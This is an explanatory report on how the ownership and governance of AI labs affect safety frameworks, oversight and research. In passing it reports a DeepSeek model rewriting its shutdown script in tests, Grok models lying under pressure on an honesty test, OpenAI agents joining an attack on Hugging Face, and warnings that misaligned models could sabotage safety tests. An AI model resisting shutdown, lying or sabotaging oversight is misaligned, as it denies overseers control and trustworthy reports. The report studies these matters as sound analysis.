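Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, so its directors, like Anthropic's, had to consider society as well as profits. By 9 May 2024 xAI had given up that status. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Outsiders learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC found it in state records.

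xAI's status as a public benefit corporation may not have restrained it much while it lasted, since only shareholders could have enforced it and Musk controlled the company. The status was also easy to drop. xAI only had to satisfy its own owners and file some papers, whereas OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object before it could reorganise.

In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network. SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX went public in June. Musk held over 82% of the votes at the listing, which lets him elect every director. A director who thought a new version of Grok, xAI's model, was dangerous could object or resign, but Musk could replace them.

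The listing did make xAI somewhat more open. SpaceX now has to publish audited accounts and warn investors about serious risks, which is how the public learned the price of its compute contract with Anthropic. But securities law protects investors, and SpaceX can comply by disclosing a danger to them without reducing it.

xAI has been slow to write and follow safety rules:

| Date | What happened |
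|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025 |
| February 2025 | xAI published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a finished version within three months |
| May 2025 | It missed that deadline |
| July 2025 | It released Grok 4 without a safety report, a day after an earlier version had praised Hitler on X |
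| August 2025 | It published the finished framework and a short safety report on Grok 4 |

xAI's finished framework included a numerical limit that outsiders could understand, which is rare. xAI judged the risk of losing control of a model with a test called MASK. The test takes the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then pressures the model to say something else and counts a contradiction as a lie. xAI promised to keep the share of lies below 50%.

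Grok 4 scored 43%. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, scored 49%, which was within the 50% limit even though it lied more often than the model it replaced. That limit is very lenient for a test of honesty, and a model's willingness to lie is only one part of the danger, since a fairly honest model could still be very good at breaking out of a test environment. Still, a clear number made it possible to see that the model was getting worse by xAI's own measure. Google refers only to an "acceptable level" of risk, which doesn't allow that comparison.

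At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to make them look nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January X limited the tool to paying users. Within a week, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

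Like the harms from Meta's chatbots, those from the image tool fell outside the catastrophic risks the framework covers. The episode is still informative because xAI could have switched the tool off within hours of seeing the first images. Instead it took more than two weeks, and it tightened the rules most when governments threatened its access to users. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so xAI's promises on catastrophic risk now also have some legal weight.

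### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, though they are better known for supplying compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, leads Microsoft's in-house AI lab, and Amazon develops a family of models called Nova. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both companies among twelve developers with published frameworks. Their frameworks from February 2025 both covered weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft's also covered AI that acts autonomously, and Amazon's covered automated AI research. At both companies, executives decide whether a risky model is safe enough to release. Neither company has a controlling shareholder, so investors could in principle replace the board. Both companies can delay their own models more easily than most labs, because they have large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and can sell those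 companies' models to their customers.

### Does a rich parent make a lab safer?

Alphabet and Meta can pay for a delay out of advertising revenue, and they have a great deal to lose from a disaster. Under its AI law, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Alphabet's revenue was a little over $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. A small start-up with a similar model would risk far less.

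Google's handling of its early chatbots is good evidence that concern for reputation can hold a company back. By 2021 Google had LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation, but it kept it from the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that a company of Google's size faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers.

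Google's restraint didn't last once ChatGPT threatened its search business, which pays for most of what Alphabet does. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March. Google had plenty of money throughout, but it now risked losing users to a competitor. A rich parent company removes a lab's pressure to raise funds but can add pressure to protect the parent's existing products.

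Alphabet is also an ordinary company with no public mission in its charter, so its directors have no wider duty that anyone could enforce. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the 2014 sale, and Google's principles had ruled out AI for weapons since 2018. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. He may have changed his mind, but he would have had no legal means of keeping the pledge in place if he had not.

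### Is it safer to have one person in charge?

Founders increasingly keep control when their companies sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

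That is a fair answer to investors who say founder control is bad for business, though founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to demand extra votes. It is much less relevant to safety, because a company can enrich its shareholders while harming other people.

The safety argument for founder control is that a founder can accept losses that other shareholders would not. Zuckerberg did this for years with virtual reality, on which Meta lost more than $10 billion in 2021 alone. A founder who thought a model was dangerous could likewise accept the losses from holding it back. But Zuckerberg still faced pressure from the market. Meta's shares fell by about 64% in 2022. That October the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging him to cut staff and spending, and in November Meta laid off 11,000 people. Altimeter couldn't have outvoted him, but the low share price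 made it harder to pay and keep employees.

A founder who can ignore investors can also ignore directors and safety staff. Some invented numbers help show the cost. Suppose that a careful person who reviews a dangerous model spots the danger 60% of the time, and wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time. A founder who decides alone will have exactly that record. Five directors who judge independently do better if a majority decides, and catch almost every danger if any one of them can insist on a delay:

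| Who decides | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | 60% | 10% |
| A majority of five independent directors | 68% | 1% |
| Any one of five independent directors | 99% | 41% |

Letting any director stop a release would delay two in five safe models. The majority vote does better than the founder on both counts. But these results depend on the directors making up their own minds. If they follow the founder because he can remove them, five directors are no better than one person, so adding respected people to the board of Meta or SpaceX would do little by itself. Anthropic's founders are in a slightly different position, because most of the seven must agree before they can use their controlling share.

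The numbers also depend on the assumption that the founder wants to stop dangerous models. If he does, his control lets him pursue that aim despite impatient shareholders, but nobody else in the company can enforce it if he stops caring. Musk's views have been hard to predict. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI less than two weeks before the letter came out.

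## How do owners and the state shape safety commitments at Chinese labs?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek about as firmly as Elon Musk controls SpaceX. But every Chinese lab, whoever owns it, has to get a model through a government review before offering it to the Chinese public. The reviewers mostly check what the model will write about politics and other sensitive subjects. They pay much less attention to whether it could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, so protection against those dangers depends largely on the labs.

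### Founders, shareholders and state investors

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba (Qwen models) | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Private, preparing to list | New York and Hong Kong | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| Who has most control | Liang, its founder | Senior managers, who nominate most directors | Its founders and their allies |
| State investors | Telecoms companies, financial firms and a national AI fund | A 1% stake in a subsidiary, reported in 2023 | Funds backed by several cities, including Beijing and Hangzhou |

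MiniMax, another prominent start-up, listed in Hong Kong in the same week as Zhipu. A third, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was still private in June 2026, when it was valued at $30 billion.

DeepSeek took its first outside money that month, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion of it himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). He had told investors that DeepSeek's only interest was making its models more intelligent.

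Investors in DeepSeek's much larger second funding round got no votes, and the national AI fund was the only investor in the first round to get any, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The fund invested about 1 billion yuan in June, directly rather than through Liang's partnership. At DeepSeek's valuation then, that bought about 0.25% of the company.

The state's share of the funding rose from 2% in the first round to 27% in the second, as 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) reports. But the partnership that holds the second-round money owns only 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, so the state's stake from that round is small:

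27% × 17.3% ≈ 4.7%

State investors can't outvote Liang, though he may well listen to them. He will need state regulators' approval to list DeepSeek on Shanghai's technology market, and the company has hired a state-backed broker for the listing.

When the Chinese state has sought a formal say in a technology company, it has usually wanted that say over content. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had bought a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over online video and a web browser.

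### Too few chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has since revised the rules several times. Lawfare reports that almost every AI researcher its contributors met in China complained of having too little compute.

DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two funding rounds, enough to cover Anthropic's compute commitments for about four months. Chinese labs also can't turn money into compute as easily as American labs can. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. Its new shareholders include the Chinese chip makers SMIC and CXMT, much as Nvidia and AMD have bought shares in Anthropic.

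A shortage of chips could both help and harm safety. A lab with few chips trains fewer models and probably reaches dangerous abilities later. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, cites several people who said that such a lab also has less compute to spare for testing. They had an interest in seeing the American chip restrictions relaxed, and many useful tests need very little compute compared with training. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model for five kinds of danger through an ordinary online connection.

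Chip shortages also help explain why Chinese labs so often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A lab that can't serve many customers itself can still win users if other companies run its model on their own hardware. The lab gains a reputation and a developer community but gives up revenue. Technicians at Moonshot said their researchers favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the income from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. As more of these labs answer to shareholders, the marketing teams may win this argument more often. Alibaba already keeps the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

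### Why open release changes what a lab can promise

Once a lab has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. It therefore can't keep a promise to withdraw a dangerous model, and neither its board nor its founder can halt the model's use.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for, compared the model with and without guardrails. These are extra protections around the model that someone who downloads it can leave out.

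- Without guardrails, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests. With them, it did so in 12%.
- When testers kept adapting their tricks to get around its safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by between 18 and 47 points, depending on the danger.

The shutdown figures may be unreliable because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Concordia AI also found that the model was less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models. For example, it could help a person find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

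For a lab that publishes weights, the most durable safeguard is to leave dangerous abilities out of the model. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the training data and the model's practice tasks. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the hacking data it used to train Hy4.

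Moonshot's rule is weaker than it sounds because it depends on what other labs' models can do. A joint American and British evaluation found that the earlier Kimi K3 roughly matched leading American models from about six months before. A lab that far behind can publish every model it makes without extending the frontier. Moonshot did more than its rule seems to require when it removed the data, but someone with enough chips and skill could train the missing ability back in.

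The Chinese government could restrict open release but has so far chosen not to. In July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign downloads with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*. The export controls it proposed in October were milder. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, but ban the export of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot announced its changes about a week later. The proposal may have influenced the announcement, but Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then.

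### What Chinese labs have promised

| Commitment | Chinese signatories | Catastrophic risks | Promise to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu at first; MiniMax and others by February 2025 | Central | Yes, above a limit each company sets |
| China's AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | A small part | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, July 2025 | Many of the same companies, but not DeepSeek | Somewhat more | No |

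MLex (2025) reported the additions to the list of Seoul signatories. Signing made little visible difference at first. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, though it said compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, openness and research. A company could keep all these promises and still release a model its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The 2025 version adds a little more on preventing frontier risks and working with other countries. The association that issued it describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members promise to accept public supervision but face no penalty for breaking the commitments.

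Safety frameworks with capability thresholds are rarer. METR's list of twelve developers with published frameworks did not include a Chinese company. The best-known Chinese framework is the one Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI in 2025 and published alongside test results. The lab closest to the state therefore made a more specific commitment than the companies did. It also risked less by doing so, because it doesn't depend on selling a leading model.

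### What the government tests before release

Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to assess the safety of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and to register it with the authorities, before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules apply equally to a founder's private company and a listed group.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company then carries out three main tests:

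1. It puts at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. It asks questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It asks harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

Because of the third test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. Pass rates like these suit harms that build up over many answers, such as prejudice or propaganda, but they are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The standard also advises companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

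ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the review usually takes two to five months and that companies can submit only finished models. That is much longer than the roughly four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. Chinese labs can tolerate the delay partly because their domestic rivals face it too, which is the condition Dario Amodei wants for a slowdown. But the review comes too late to prevent an accident during training. It also doesn't cover models used only internally, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

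The government has begun to take catastrophic risks more seriously. In September 2026 China's main AI standards body published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly covers loss of control. The framework is guidance for now, but Thorbecke (2026) also reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials plan legislation covering the whole life of an AI system.

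### Does state oversight make a lab's own safeguards less necessary?

Chinese oversight has clear advantages over a voluntary promise, because no founder can opt out of it and the government can punish a company that disobeys. For example, China has banned virtual partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg decided for himself how far the company's romantic chatbots could go with teenagers, and Meta took almost two years to act on its staff's warnings. A lab's own policy matters less for a harm like this, where officials know what they want to prevent.

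The ruling party also has a strong interest in keeping AI under control, since a system that nobody can direct threatens the party as well as the public. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority lack the specialised skill to evaluate frontier models. Chinese regulators can consult experts who have it, but they have no power to stop a release.

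Officials also rank the dangers differently. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. That gap suggests that state oversight has not made corporate safeguards unnecessary. So does DeepSeek's model, which presumably passed the government's review but was still fairly easy to trick.

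Regulators also enforce rules through campaigns that *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), quoted in *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, describes as "selective and uneven". Together, this evidence suggests that state oversight can replace much of a lab's own work on content, but very little of its work on catastrophic risk.

### Do Chinese labs do less about catastrophic risk than American ones?

Published evidence suggests that Chinese labs have done less on safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6%, or about 31. The Asia Society's researchers found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than a research priority of their own. The rules are mostly about content, so a lab with that attitude would have little reason to study loss of control.

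These findings partly reflect secrecy, because a lab may test a model and tell only the government, or take part in state-backed tests that don't name the companies. Many of those 857 models were also probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. American labs vary a great deal in what they publish, too. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, while Google published more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon.

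The gap also narrowed in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page safety report on Hy4, including independent tests for catastrophic risks, which no other major Chinese AI company had done. Zhipu carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish a study of its model without reviewing or vetoing the findings. METR had less freedom with Anthropic, which could remove any part of METR's October review, and with OpenAI, whose staff had to approve what METR published in June. But METR saw much more, including internal documents and models' raw reasoning, while Concordia AI could only send questions to DeepSeek's model and study the replies. The DeepSeek study also came out more than three months after the date in the model's name, too late to inform a decision about whether to publish the weights.

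No Chinese lab is publicly known to have slowed work on a model because it had become too dangerous under the lab's own rules, as OpenAI did with its best model in August 2026. Chinese labs may not yet have had a model dangerous enough to require it.

Ownership doesn't explain the recent improvement very well. A founder's private company, a venture-backed start-up and three listed companies all took new precautions within about three months. All of them had seen the Hugging Face attack in July, and most announced their precautions after the government published its new framework in September and proposed export controls in October.

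## Does ownership affect what a lab chooses to research?

The evidence is patchy, especially on compute, but it suggests that ownership has affected labs' research less than who founded them, whom they hired and whether the research also improved their products. A lab's structure could affect how much staff and compute it gives to safety, which safety topics it studies, what it publishes, and how much effort it puts into products or into automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual structures partly so that safety research wouldn't have to pay for itself, while Chinese labs have mostly treated safety as compliance with rules.

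### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that it never got close to the promised 20% (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It received much less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more chips between budgets. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. That was roughly 3% of the staff OpenAI had six months earlier, though other employees also worked on safety.

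All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One source said nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's total then tripled every year (an invented growth rate):

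| Year | Total compute | Share for safety at 20 units a year | Share for safety at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise, on the most generous reading, and still given safety less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year. The promised compute was a shrinking share of its total, which makes the refusals harder to excuse.

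When OpenAI made this promise, a charity controlled the company, investors' profits were capped, and the company's legal documents put its mission first. The team still didn't get its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, never returned to work. The sources described him as the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The fight over who governed OpenAI may therefore have hurt safety research by sidelining a powerful advocate, even though the charity's legal control stayed the same.

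### Dissolved, or spread across the company?

Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI folded Superalignment's work into its wider research. Altman and Greg Brockman said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more testing of models under development and less theorising about future ones. Many of the researchers left anyway, and Fortune (2024) named eight more departures by late August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Schulman and Leike both joined Anthropic.

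OpenAI broke up two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

The latest change is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI told Constantin that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now lead the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

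A good reason to spread safety staff across a lab is that people who work beside a model's developers can notice a problem early and change the training. But a separate team with its own budget at least knows when managers have turned down its requests, as Superalignment did. Once its members are scattered, it is hard to tell how much safety research the company does, and they may report to a manager who is also responsible for making the models more capable.

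The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since its restructuring in October 2025. But two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, so the restructuring can't have started the pattern.

Companies with quite different owners made similar changes within about 14 months, whether a charity, a founder or ordinary shareholders were in charge. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. Both said the work would continue elsewhere in the company.

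### What the labs studied before 2025

Counts of published papers give the best comparison of research topics, but the most detailed counts are now out of date. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 |
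| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the outset | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

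The most popular topic, training with human feedback, was also the most useful commercially. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting topics that did little for their products, reputation or legal compliance, such as interactions between AI systems. Two years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

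Labs took up control research when they needed it themselves. By August 2026, Anthropic had thousands of agents working on its own systems and used software to check their actions before they took effect. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions that month. OpenAI also monitored most of its internal coding agents. Both labs had a practical reason to do this work, regardless of what their charters required.

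*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 12% of those from six American universities. The companies may have kept more of their other research secret, which would raise safety's share of what they published.

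Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying harms that appear once people use a product. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%, so commercial incentives may explain some of the neglect, but probably not most of it. The count is also crude, since it relied on keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

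More recent counts cover the whole field rather than individual labs. *Brainrot* (2026) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences that were about safety rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. A lab that published more on safety over those years may simply have followed the trend.

### What Google and Meta changed

Google DeepMind published far more than the smaller labs. Strauss and colleagues credit it with 969 generative AI papers over the five years they studied, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic, after dividing credit for papers whose authors came from several institutions. But its output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Its researchers had also taken on more product work since the merger with Google Brain.

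The fall in papers makes Google's safety research harder for outsiders to use or check, though it doesn't mean that Google did less of it. Google's owners hadn't changed, but ChatGPT had given them a reason to keep secrets from competitors. Anthropic gave METR a similar reason for its redactions in November 2026.

Meta changed even more. Its research group FAIR, founded in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, had published long-term research openly for a decade. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, but spared Zuckerberg's new superintelligence lab. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

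Meta is probably the clearest case of ownership affecting research, because Zuckerberg's control let him change the company's priorities within months, but competition explains why he wanted to. Most of FAIR's work was not about catastrophic risk, so the change is better evidence about open, long-term research than about safety.

### Using AI to do the research

Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of it.

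To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages written in July and grouped them into categories. One set of Claude models investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated, according to IT之家. Anthropic therefore relied on its own models to rate their own contribution. The rise since February is probably real, given its size, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

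The share of work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds that work up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI was probably contributing to the faster improvement.

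The pressure to automate grows as a lab does more of it. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job gets faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 90% makes the work go 10 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it go 20 times as fast, so the last few steps add more speed than all the earlier ones. Those steps include the human checks. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond.

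Anthropic's staff already read very little of what its agents do. Its monitoring software flags one or two records in every thousand, about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million records overall.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned model in this position could sabotage safety tests or pass its faults on to the models it helps build. They also claim that the 26% figure means companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. That doesn't follow, because an agent can lead an experiment without deciding whether to release a model. Elsewhere in the report, they say people still make those decisions.

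Automated research is central to Anthropic's business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, and OpenAI also aims to automate research. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Both labs have raced to automate research, Anthropic under a trust that doesn't profit from it and OpenAI under the control of a charity. Some of the agents may be doing safety research, which could benefit from automation as much as any other kind, so the share of their work that goes to safety matters more than the total.

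### Grants from outside the labs

Grants can pay for research that a lab has no commercial reason to do. OpenAI has made such grants since at least December 2023, when it announced a $10 million programme for outside work on superalignment. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is very large by the standards of AI safety funding, but much of it will go to medicine, and the money for "AI resilience" can go to protecting society from misuse as well as to making models safer.

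Anthropic's founders could eventually give even more, since the shares they have pledged to donate were worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Neither they nor the company's Public Benefit Fund has to spend anything on safety research. Ownership still matters, because a listed company with ordinary shareholders would find it hard to justify giving away tens of billions of dollars.

Outside researchers could use this money for the topics that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect. They would still depend on the labs for access to unreleased models and for records of how customers use the released ones. They might also hesitate to publish damaging findings about a lab whose shares fund their work.

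### What explains the choices better than ownership?

Research topics have often followed people from one lab to another. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI, then purely a charity, and Google-owned DeepMind co-wrote one of the founding papers on training with human feedback. Two of the researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic, and a third, Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic and made it one of the company's specialities.

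Commercial usefulness explains which research topics grew fastest, such as human feedback and agent monitoring. It doesn't explain why interpretability was the second most popular topic in 2022–2024, when it had few commercial uses. Olah's presence at Anthropic and the company's appeal to safety researchers better explain that.

Ownership structure may still affect research indirectly. Anthropic's public mission probably helped it recruit people like Leike, who then shaped its research. But a company can attract staff with its mission without having an unusual legal form. DeepMind has kept a respected safety group for years inside an ordinary company.

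### What compute data would settle it

A lab that wanted to do more safety research could afford it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements. In the model, the pace of progress depends on the square root of the compute spent on it. If the lab moved ten percentage points from capability research to safety, it would triple its safety compute, and its progress would slow to:

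√(40 ÷ 50) ≈ 89% of the original pace

The lab could instead take the compute from customers. In one scenario that assumes a very high risk, doing so early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Those percentages depend on guesses about the danger, so they aren't reliable estimates of the real risk, but they are a reason to find out how a lab divides its compute.

Labs rarely publish the share of their compute that goes to safety research. Anthropic's accounts don't separate safety from its other research computing. In September the company reported how it had divided its compute during the week of 13 to 20 July, but one week can't show a trend. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

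To test whether ownership affects research, outsiders would need the same quarterly compute breakdown from several labs, covering periods before and after a change in structure. If, for example, safety's share of compute fell from 6% to 4% at OpenAI after its restructuring but stayed level at other labs, that would suggest the restructuring was the cause. If it fell by two points at every lab, competition would be the more likely cause. Anthropic's July figures predate its stock-market listing, so they could serve as a baseline if the company keeps publishing such figures.

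The figures would also need a fixed definition of safety research. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder. Work on human feedback, for example, was both. A lab could double its reported safety share by relabelling existing work, so an outside evaluator would have to examine a sample of projects and the compute requests that managers refused. Anthropic says it will let embedded evaluators monitor its measurements. If they could also see the refused requests, they could spot another case like Superalignment's while the team still existed.

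## Do labs with special structures behave more safely?

Outsiders can't compare how much computing power the labs devote to safety, because no lab publishes enough about it, but several groups have graded the labs on what they promise, disclose and do. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic, which has a trust, came first, and OpenAI, which a charity controls, came second. Google DeepMind, which has no such structure, came a close third.

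### How nine labs scored

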